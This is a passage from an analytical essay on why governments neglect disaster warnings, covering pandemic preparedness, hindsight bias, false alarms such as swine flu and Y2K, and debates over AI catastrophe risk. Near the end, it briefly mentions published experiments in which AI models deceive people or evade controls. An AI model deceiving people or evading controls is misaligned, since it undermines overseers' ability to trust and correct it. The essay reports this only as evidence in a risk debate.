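The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists brought an influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and found that the country could not make enough masks and medicines for itself. Officials drafted their report that October, about three months before the real pandemic began. That was too little time to build factories, so the failure to act on this exercise is weaker evidence of neglect than Britain's failure to act after Cygnus.

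The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national plan dated from 2011 and assumed influenza. Planners thought influenza would spread too quickly to stop, so they prepared to cope with large numbers of sick and dead people and gave little thought to mass testing or quarantine. Yet in February 2016 officials had held an exercise, called Alice, about MERS, another coronavirus disease. Participants discussed quarantine and asked for a briefing on how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before.

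Voters' lack of interest explains only part of this. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Britain had planned for pandemics for years, and its official risk register put influenza near the top. Its planners had a fixed belief that the next pandemic would be influenza, much as Turner described, so a bigger budget might only have improved the influenza plan. This belief seems to have done at least as much harm as neglect.

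### The influenza of 1977

People probably caused at least one pandemic themselves. A type of influenza virus called H1N1 disappeared in 1957 and came back twenty years later, first in China and then in the Soviet Union. The new virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one can hardly have circulated unnoticed for a quarter of a century, and the likeliest explanation is that somebody had kept it in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a trial of a vaccine made with live virus. (The American swine flu programme of 1976 had revived interest in this type of virus.)

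Most people over about 25 had some immunity from earlier infections, and the illness was usually mild. No government admitted responsibility, and no public inquiry followed. Only specialists who compared the viruses could see that anything was odd, so politicians had nothing to gain from tightening laboratory rules.

### Governments that did prepare

In May 2015 a man brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East and visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed it. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where the disease was spreading. 186 people caught it and 38 died. Parliament then gave health officials wider powers to trace patients' movements through phone and bank-card records, and a new rule allowed emergency approval of tests. The national disease agency hired more investigators, and in December 2019 its staff happened to rehearse for an unknown pneumonia arriving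 from China. They met testing companies in late January 2020 and approved the first commercial test a week later.

After SARS, Taiwan created a permanent command centre for epidemics and required hospitals to keep stocks of protective equipment. It began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan and about 900 in South Korea, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain. Taiwan is an island and could control its borders more easily than most countries, so its reforms probably don't explain all of the difference. Reforms can also fail when they are needed. After SARS, China built an electronic system for hospitals to report outbreaks directly to the capital, but officials in Wuhan reportedly kept the first Covid-19 cases out of it.

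Earlier experience of a similar disease, which South Korea and Taiwan both had, was neither enough on its own nor strictly necessary for a country to respond well to Covid-19. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, which held inquiries and created a national public health agency in 2004. But by 2019 the agency was throwing away expired masks without replacing them all, and its system for spotting foreign outbreaks had stopped sending alerts. New Zealand had no SARS deaths and still kept Covid-19 out for long periods.

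South Korea may have been prepared for COVID-19 because its MERS outbreak was less than five years earlier, and Gallagher's homeowners took longer than that to forget a flood. That doesn't explain Taiwan, where SARS was seventeen years earlier. Taiwan had turned the lessons of SARS into requirements that hospitals had to meet every year, which worked like an insurance policy that renews automatically. New outbreaks of bird flu in China also kept reminding Taiwan of the danger, whereas Canada's next pandemic after SARS was the mild one of 2009. With so few countries to compare, we can't tell how much each of these factors mattered. South Korea and Taiwan were also lucky that COVID-19, like SARS and MERS, was caused by a coronavirus, so their preparations suited it.

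### Preparedness since Covid-19

In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which commits countries to better monitoring and fairer access to vaccines. They left the hardest part, how to share samples of dangerous viruses and the products that companies develop from them, to an annex. Poorer countries want a guaranteed supply of vaccines in return for their samples, while richer countries with large drug companies are wary of binding those companies. The annex was due by May 2026 but is still unfinished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO members adopt the annex, and sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

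The United States, long the WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026, and Argentina also announced its withdrawal. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that companies developed fastest against Covid-19.

Forgetting alone doesn't explain this neglect of prevention after Covid-19, though it looks like what followed SARS and Ebola. In his order to leave the WHO, President Trump cited its handling of the pandemic as one reason. Lockdowns and vaccines became partisan issues, so a politician can now win votes by opposing the institutions meant to prevent another pandemic. Public support for prevention has still lasted better than the cycle would predict. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for more prevention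 spending had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice the fall in support for relief, but respondents still put prevention first. Some governments have also kept preparing. Britain held a large new pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, as the Inquiry had recommended.

### Covid-19 as a guide to AI

People who worry about AI often distinguish a sudden leap in its abilities from a "slow takeoff", in which the economy changes dramatically over several years before the most powerful systems arrive. Many found the slow version reassuring because it would give governments time to learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a danger. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that governments had all three of these advantages with the virus and mostly wasted them (*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic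 for slow AI takeoff*, 2020). Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, and most did not use that time.

She also argued that lessons from SARS had not carried over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and that lessons from weaker AI might not carry over to stronger systems. Her claim about SARS is too pessimistic, since South Korea and Taiwan made very good use of what they had learned from similar diseases. Their success supports a narrower version of her point, that lessons carry over when the next danger resembles the last one.

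Krakovna expected AI sceptics to keep looking prudent, and the risks to keep seeming overblown, until it was too late. This has proved only partly true. The heads of leading AI companies now warn about the danger themselves, although Trump has called fears of extinction a hoax. In a later comment she was more hopeful, because she believed governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant of Covid-19 than to the original virus. Smaller AI disasters might give institutions similar practice. But even with practice, governments made mistakes, as when Britain and Canada banned travel to keep Omicron out although it was already spreading at home.

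In September 2026 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman argued instead that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid-19 both involved "a failure of imagination", because experts had prepared for such events in theory but few people pictured them happening. He would rather warn about AI and be wrong than stay quiet. He wants the United States and China to jointly defend power grids, water systems and the internet, and then to agree on limits that would stop AI systems from causing catastrophes by themselves.

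A lack of imagination doesn't seem to have been the main reason governments were unprepared for Covid-19. The planners of the Crimson Contagion exercise imagined a respiratory virus from China that would kill more than half a million Americans. British planners did fail to imagine a disease unlike influenza, but nobody completed even the recommendations from their influenza exercise. Novelists, film-makers and AI companies have described AI disasters for years, so another vivid scenario will probably change little unless somebody has a reason to pay for precautions.

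Psychology gives no clear prediction for AI either. Meyer and Kunreuther would expect people to underrate a disaster that has never happened. But in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, who says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. He thinks AI causes so much concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them he would worry far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. If Hammitt is right, voters might support action on AI more readily than on influenza, at least until they get used to AI.

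The comparison with Covid-19 is weakest in that many people want AI, whereas nobody wants a virus. Mask stocks decayed from neglect rather than opposition. AI has users who find it helpful, companies that expect to profit, armed forces that want an advantage and investors who are funding friendly candidates in the 2026 US elections. Restricting AI could also mean giving up new medicines or economic growth, a much larger sacrifice than a warehouse of masks. Friedman cites reports that Trump dismisses fears about AI because a slowdown in the AI boom could crash the stock market and cause a recession. On this evidence, preventing an AI disaster should be politically harder than preparing for a pandemic.

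In other ways, preventing AI disasters should be easier than preventing pandemics. A government can forbid the release of a model, but it can't stop a virus from jumping from an animal to a person by forbidding it. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they can pay for precautions whether or not voters notice. Friedman quotes Eric Beinhocker, an Oxford researcher who wants companies to be liable for harm that their AI agents cause. Liability would make companies consider the cost of a possible disaster now, much as it did for the insurers who turned away asbestos workers before officials acted. It would do less to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

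## The view that warnings look clear only afterwards and that trial and error works

Sceptics doubt two assumptions behind the explanations so far: that the warnings were good enough to act on at the time, and that acting sooner would have done more good than harm. They argue that people can rarely pick out the right warning until a disaster has shown which one mattered. They also argue that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, so too much prevention can leave people less safe.

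### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading secret Japanese messages, so critics later suspected negligence, or even a plot by the president. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) offered a less sinister explanation in *Pearl Harbor*, distinguishing signals, the clues that point to an enemy's next move, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or conflicting information around them.

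Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, some intelligence pointed to Hawaii, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier false alarms had made America less alert, and planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning. Washington did send Hawaii a war warning on 27 November. The Army commander there thought sabotage was the likeliest threat, so his men parked their aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

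Investigators who know that Japan bombed Pearl Harbor can search the files for every message that mentions Hawaii. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. If Japan had attacked the Panama Canal instead, they would probably have found embarrassing messages about Panama in the same files. An inquiry that starts from a disaster will therefore nearly always find a warning, but the warning's existence alone is weak evidence that anyone should have recognised it beforehand.

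Even at Pearl Harbor, noise was only part of the problem. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and a passage in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) lists other causes of surprise. Everyone may assume somebody else is dealing with the danger. Officials procrastinate, or disagree for too long to decide in time. People also wait until they are sure the moment has arrived, which is usually too late. Better intelligence would do little to prevent these failures, because the people involved may already have seen the signal.

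### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing how an event ended changes how likely that ending seems. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four outcomes were false. All five groups then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

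In one version, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them those who had read the ending rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from early defeats. Members of an inquiry face the same temptation to favour facts that fit the outcome when they choose which of thousands of documents to quote.

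Trying to set aside knowledge of the ending didn't help much. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the ending to answer as if they didn't. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know it. In the third, students had to guess how others who didn't know the ending had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. This task is the closest to an inquiry's, since an inquiry has to judge what other people could have known.

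Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a register of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect. The other also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome put its probability at 59 per cent, then lowered this to 49 per cent when asked to judge as if in foresight. So people may be better at setting hindsight aside than Fischhoff thought, at least when asked to.

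On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and the largest increase was three and a half times. If the same increase applied to rare disasters, a danger of one in a thousand would look like one of about one in 300, which is still unlikely. But the figures can't safely be extended that far, because the endings in the experiment started at between 6 and 44 per cent and the effect was stronger for the less likely ones.

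*Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) discusses a real case from 2012, when an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. Bernstein thinks the judges overestimated what the seven could have known. But the prosecution objected to the reassurance that residents received before the earthquake, not to a failure to predict it. Two years later, an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld the conviction of the official, who had told residents there was no danger. The case is therefore partly about what was said at the time, even if it also shows hindsight bias.

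### Warnings that people rejected at the time

Hindsight bias can make a risk look more obvious than it was, but it can't account for warnings that people gave before the disaster. The deputy borough engineer at Aberfan wrote about the danger to the school three years before the coal tip buried it. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers warned that the O-ring seals might fail in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Both warnings were specific and reached people with the power to act.

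A sceptic can still reply, in the spirit of Perrow's objection to inquiries, that other engineers may have written equally firm warnings before flights that landed safely. This is a good reply where warnings are plentiful and vague, as with the reports that swamped the American nuclear regulator before Three Mile Island. How far it excuses ignoring a warning depends on how often such warnings turn out to be false, which few organisations measure, and on how much effort it takes to check them. Engineers who worried about *Columbia*'s wing were asking for photographs, which would have taken so little effort that even a manager who had heard a hundred false alarms could have agreed.

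### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a theory of safety on the premise that most dangers are hard to foresee. His *Anticipation versus Resilience* contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and one source of it is a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases.

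Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that resilience is usually better than anticipation. He observes that the same things bring both safety and harm, as when a medicine cures most patients and injures a few. Nobody can predict all the effects, so people have to try new things, preferably on a small scale, to discover what they do. A regulator that forbids any trial until somebody has proved it harmless is asking for what he called "trial without error". This prevents some injuries, but it also keeps people from discovering benefits, including technologies that would have reduced older dangers.

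Prevention can also do harm that is easy to miss. Money spent on a danger that never arrives can't be used against a real one. France's unused influenza vaccine from 2009 is the kind of expense Wildavsky had in mind. He thought such spending mattered because richer societies are healthier. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, concludes from this that a safety rule should have to save more people than its cost kills. Bans can do harm more directly. Contemporary Thinkers' summary of Wildavsky's work explains that if a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may switch to one that nobody knows much about.

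Wildavsky supported anticipation in some cases. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, reports that he preferred it when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. If only one of these was true, he still favoured resilience, because prevention might do more harm than good. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had already described another exception. If the smallest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

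The first exception covers more cases than Wildavsky's admirers tend to notice. The vincristine deaths were easy to predict because the same error had killed patients before, and a fixed procedure seems to have eventually stopped them. Repeated disasters are generally the easiest to predict and the best understood. A society that ignores the lessons of its last disaster is also failing at trial and error, because the method works only if somebody corrects the error.

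Wildavsky reasoned that society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep appearing, so the safety that new things bring must outweigh their dangers. The sociologist Short objected that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that part of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health. We cannot tell from a falling death rate how much of the credit belongs to enterprise and how much to regulation. Short also complained that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms without asking who got which. Shareholders and theatre audiences, for example, benefited from risks taken by the asbestos workers of Rochdale.

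Asbestos shows another problem with trial and error, which works only if mistakes show up quickly, while the trial is still small and somebody has a reason to stop it. Mesothelioma took decades to appear, by which time asbestos was in buildings all over Europe. The makers of leaded petrol introduced it to whole countries at once and paid for nearly all the research that might have revealed the mistake.

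### Choosing between precaution and resilience

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost £10 billion. Ignoring any special aversion to large losses, a precaution that removes the danger is worth taking if it costs less than £100 million, counting the value of whatever it stops people from doing. If good emergency services could limit the damage to £1 billion, the precaution would add only £10 million of benefit. Resilience therefore weakens the case for precaution where people can recover from most of the harm, but makes little difference where the loss is irreversible. These figures also depend on the estimated chance of an accident, so people who disagree about that will disagree about how much the precaution is worth.

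The history of pandemics partly supports each side. Britain planned for the wrong disease, which supports Wildavsky, since a more general capacity to respond would have served the country better. But South Korea could respond quickly to Covid-19 only because of reforms it had made after MERS. Resilience requires money and preparation in advance, and a government can neglect it as easily as prevention, as France did with its masks.

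### Failed prophecies

Both parts of the sceptical case have reappeared in the debate about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned these claims because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. His complaint is reasonable, since building a model doesn't make anyone an expert on how society would respond to it.

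The political scientist John Mueller thinks the public has heard warnings of catastrophe many times before. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and now about AI. Mueller jokes that if humanity survives the next ten years, the alarmists can claim to have been "90 percent right".

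A forecast of 10 per cent is hard to refute, but so is a surgeon's estimate that an operation has a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. Morgenthau was plainly wrong because he was certain, but the failed prophecies are much weaker evidence against people who claim less. If five independent dangers had each carried a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 5) that all five passed harmlessly. If any of them had ended civilisation, nobody would be around to list them. The survival of past generations shows that disaster was not close to certain, but the dangers could still have been serious.

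Mueller also doesn't separate dangers that were never real from dangers that people averted. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. Most people who warn about AI would agree, and would add that somebody has to persuade society to do so. Nuclear weapons did not end civilisation, but governments negotiated limits on them, and the close calls Sagan found suggest the danger was real.

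Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats fears of technological doom as a cultural pattern, but concedes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* shows how judging predictions as a group can mislead. Its list of panics that proved wrong includes forecasts of famine and overpopulation, and a pundit's 2019 claim about how many people the next pandemic would kill. The figure may have been too high, but Covid-19 appeared that year and killed millions.

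Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts estimates of the risk from AI. The Irish Times reports those she discusses in her book *Prophecy*. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A larger study, with 89 people chosen for their forecasting records as well as other experts, put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. Véliz concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also fears that panic makes people hand power to whoever promises them safety, and points out that the people who make decisions about AI don't bear most of the risk.

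The two estimates differ partly because they concern different dates and outcomes, but much of the gap is surely disagreement. Véliz is right that neither figure deserves much trust, but if the odds are unknown, nobody can be sure they are low. She suspects that the lower estimate is closer to the truth, and even 0.38 per cent of the world's population is about 30 million people. Her last point, about who bears the risk, is a reason for more outside control over AI companies, whatever the odds.

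### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed sceptical argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, however important they have been. They argue that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will change society at the speed at which organisations learn to use it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give the timescale as "over decades". If they are right, most mistakes should come to light while AI still has a limited role, and there will be time to correct them.

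Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with research to reduce uncertainty about them. They oppose drastic measures that assume a superintelligent AI would be hard to control, such as confining advanced models to a few approved developers. They argue that such measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because they would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems.

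They announced a book on the same ideas when they published the essay, and added a companion guide in September 2025. Kapoor has also argued that certain features make a government intervention "extraordinary", according to a summary by Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with the argument. Such interventions tend to restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government procedures. The first feature is close to Wildavsky's complaint about trial without error. On its own it would also cover aircraft certification and new drug approval, which hardly anyone considers extraordinary, so the argument needs the other two as well. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, the original essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

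*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique written about a year after the essay, argues that although the effects of AI may arrive gradually, at least at first, that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, but for a different reason. Slowing down, the critic argues, would weaken defences while adversaries improved their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter has moved slightly towards the critics' position since the Hugging Face break-in, after which it said that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

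A more basic difficulty is that the essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and they did not try to assign probabilities to the others. Someone could accept that AI will most likely be normal and still want precautions against a 5 per cent chance that it won't be, particularly if the first serious error might be irreversible. They can answer that drastic precautions would leave society worse off in the other 95 per cent of cases. That is a good argument against a long halt to AI development, which would give up most of the benefits. It applies much less to better security for power grids or compulsory reporting of incidents, which would be useful even if AI turned out to be as normal as electricity.

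## Whether a true warning can be told from a false alarm in advance

An organisation that receives many warnings has to choose which to act on before it knows which are true. Suppose it receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. If its reviewers pass 80 per cent of the true warnings and 20 per cent of the false ones, they pass 40 true warnings and 190 false ones. Only about 17 per cent of the warnings that pass (40 out of 230) are true.

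It can still make sense to act on all 230. If ignoring a true warning leads to a loss of £1 million, and a precaution that removes the danger costs £100,000, the organisation spends £23 million to avoid £40 million in losses. Acting is worthwhile as long as the precaution costs less than 17 per cent of the loss. But the money will look wasted about five times out of six. The reviewers will also have rejected ten true warnings, which an inquiry could later find in the files. A rejected warning has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being true (10 out of 770), so it is still worth checking if the check is very cheap.

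A second review of the same quality would raise the share of passed warnings that are true from 17 per cent to 46 per cent, but it would also reject another eight true warnings. As with Sagan's alarms, this holds only if the errors in the two reviews are independent. The result also depends heavily on how many warnings are true to begin with, which hardly anyone knows. If one in 200 were true, only 2 per cent of the warnings that passed the first review would be true.

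The rule is much harder to apply to human extinction. Nobody can count past extinction warnings to see how many came true, so the probability is a guess. Someone who guesses 10 per cent should accept precautions 25 times as costly as someone who guesses 0.4 per cent, and neither can prove the other wrong. If the loss of humanity counts as unlimited, because it includes everyone who might have lived in future, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, and a crank's warning becomes as compelling as a scientist's. A drastic precaution may also carry a small risk of catastrophe, for instance by letting a dictatorship get ahead. These are good reasons not to apply the rule mechanically, but they don't justify ignoring the warning.

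### How common false alarms are

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late Lessons* (2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had acted on a danger that did not exist. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Many came from a few critics of regulation, including Wildavsky. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real.

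Only four cases qualified as false alarms. American officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case the previous year's blight returned just as severely. They put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. They were slow to approve irradiated food, and in 1976 they tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Of the other cases in the chapter's table, 28 are real risks, such as acid rain, and 32 are undecided. In 11, no regulator had acted. In seven, critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in six, the remedy could have created a new one.

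Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, so the four false alarms among them don't show how often regulators get things wrong. The high standard of proof also excludes the 32 undecided cases from the count of false alarms. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms.

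The definition also leaves out warnings that regulators rejected. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Much larger studies found no link, and health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout. The agencies recognised this false alarm, so it doesn't count as a regulatory false alarm.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the count earlier, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled many uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm, for example by treating a doubtful statistical association as proof of cause. The table lists the 1998 water scare in Sydney as a real risk, although nobody found any extra illness in the city, which seems to support his objection. Hansen and Tickner accept that other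 researchers might sort the cases differently.

Their study is more useful on whether anyone could have recognized in time that the four false alarms were false. They think this was practically impossible for saccharin and swine flu. Nobody could have known in 1977 that saccharin causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that doesn't seem to matter in humans.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. He had swine flu, which experts linked to the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the next health secretary, reports that 13 men fell sick and up to 500 caught the virus. Health officials searched outside the camp and found no cases that had spread from person to person.

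The outbreak fitted what specialists already expected. Many believed that a pandemic occurred about once a decade, and the last had been in 1968. On the day the government's laboratory identified the virus, *The New York Times* ran an article by Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected specialists, predicting another pandemic.

When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody said so. David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, then called a pandemic a "strong possibility" in a memorandum and recommended vaccine for everyone. Days later the health secretary told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress approved $135 million.

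Vaccinations began on 1 October, although swine flu had not reappeared. More than 40 million people had the injection. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes paralysing nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was clearly more common among the vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner add that more than 4,100 lawsuits followed and that the government paid $83 million in compensation.

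Preparing for a pandemic was reasonable by the rule in the invented example. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If spending $135 million could have prevented all of such a loss, it was worthwhile if the chance of a repeat was at least about 2 per cent for 1957, or 3.5 per cent for 1968. No vaccine would have prevented all of the loss, so the real thresholds were higher, but they were probably still below most of the advisers' private estimates.

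The worse mistake was deciding everything at once. Manufacturers had to order eggs for growing the vaccine within about two weeks, but nobody had to decide that month whether to inject it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead officials to stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have settled this in advance, perhaps by agreeing to start vaccinating only after a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer was proud of having refused to give a probability, but Neustadt and Fineberg wanted the experts to state theirs, because two people who give different numbers have to explain the difference.

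Waiting would have been risky, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and flu could cross a city in that time. In 1957 the disease arrived before doctors had used most of the vaccine. Sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow. Even so, stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm from the false alarm while keeping some of the protection, and officials could have done it without knowing in March whether the warning was true.

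### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned of widespread failures on 1 January 2000, and some people expected society to collapse. Governments and companies spent perhaps $500 billion worldwide on checks and repairs. Hardly anything went wrong on the day.

*Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, called the Y2K repairs a success and said serious disruption could have occurred without the alarm. Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, a column published five days into 2000, also argued that the benefits exceeded the costs. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concedes that the work prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted.

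Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little about Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and many small firms and schools did nothing, yet they had no serious trouble. Defenders of the repair effort reply that other countries benefited from American work. Quiggin answers that this can't be true if the danger lay in vast numbers of separate devices that each needed checking. His answer is convincing for chips inside lifts and vehicles. In CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, a former head of the US Air Force's Y2K programme says that such chips mostly did not keep calendar dates. But Quiggin's answer is less convincing for business software, because a supplier's correction could protect customers in Italy too.

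The warning was therefore partly true. The faults existed, and more than 70 per cent of American companies surveyed had run into them before 2000. Most fixed them so quickly that the public never noticed, which suggests that many organisations could have waited for something to fail and then repaired it, though hospitals and power stations could not have done so safely.

The prediction of collapse was easier to test in advance than the swine flu warning. Consultants expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur during 1999, as organisations began using dates in the new financial year. No critical system failed that year, and Quiggin argued at the time that few would fail in 2000 either, so his scepticism wasn't hindsight. Managers had little reason to listen, because anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed for a failure, while anyone who recommended repairs could take the credit if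 nothing happened. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that sceptics like him were vindicated but got no credit.

### Recognising the right expert

If there is little evidence about a danger, it may help to judge the person giving the warning. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House officials, studied experts whom people in power had ignored before disasters, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. These experts tended to be proven specialists who argued from data, questioned the consensus and felt personally responsible for getting others to act. Clarke and Eddy also proposed questions about the warning, the decision-makers and the critics. One is whether anything like the predicted disaster has happened before, because people find it hard to believe in a disaster that has never happened.

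Their past cases were all experts who had been right, and they did not apply the same questions to a comparable group who had been wrong. Many of the questions help explain why people ignore a warning but do not help determine whether it is true. People easily ignore an outlandish prediction of an unprecedented disaster, whether it is sound or foolish. Kilbourne would have scored well as an expert, since he was distinguished, argued from data and cared deeply about prevention, but he was wrong about 1976. One of their own examples, the banking analyst Meredith Whitney, foresaw trouble at Citigroup in 2007 but wrongly predicted in 2010 that 50 to 100 or more American cities and counties would default on sizeable debts.

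Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied mistaken warnings as well as true ones. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged, with a generation's hindsight, that 18 of the warnings were true and 13 false. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They were also more likely to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares, but the amount of hype made no difference.

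These signs are only rough guides. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, was not working at a research institution, and her audience was already worried about other chemicals. Mazur judged famous controversies, and the share of true warnings would probably be lower among the letters and memos that organisations receive every week. His verdicts are also open to dispute, since *Resources* treats the 1959 alarm over weedkiller on cranberries as false, while Hansen and Tickner count it as undecided.

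Warnings about AI pass only part of Mazur's test. University researchers have published experiments in which models deceive people or evade controls. But predictions of extinction usually come in interviews, books and open letters, and the public hears about AI dangers every day.

### The record of AI forecasts

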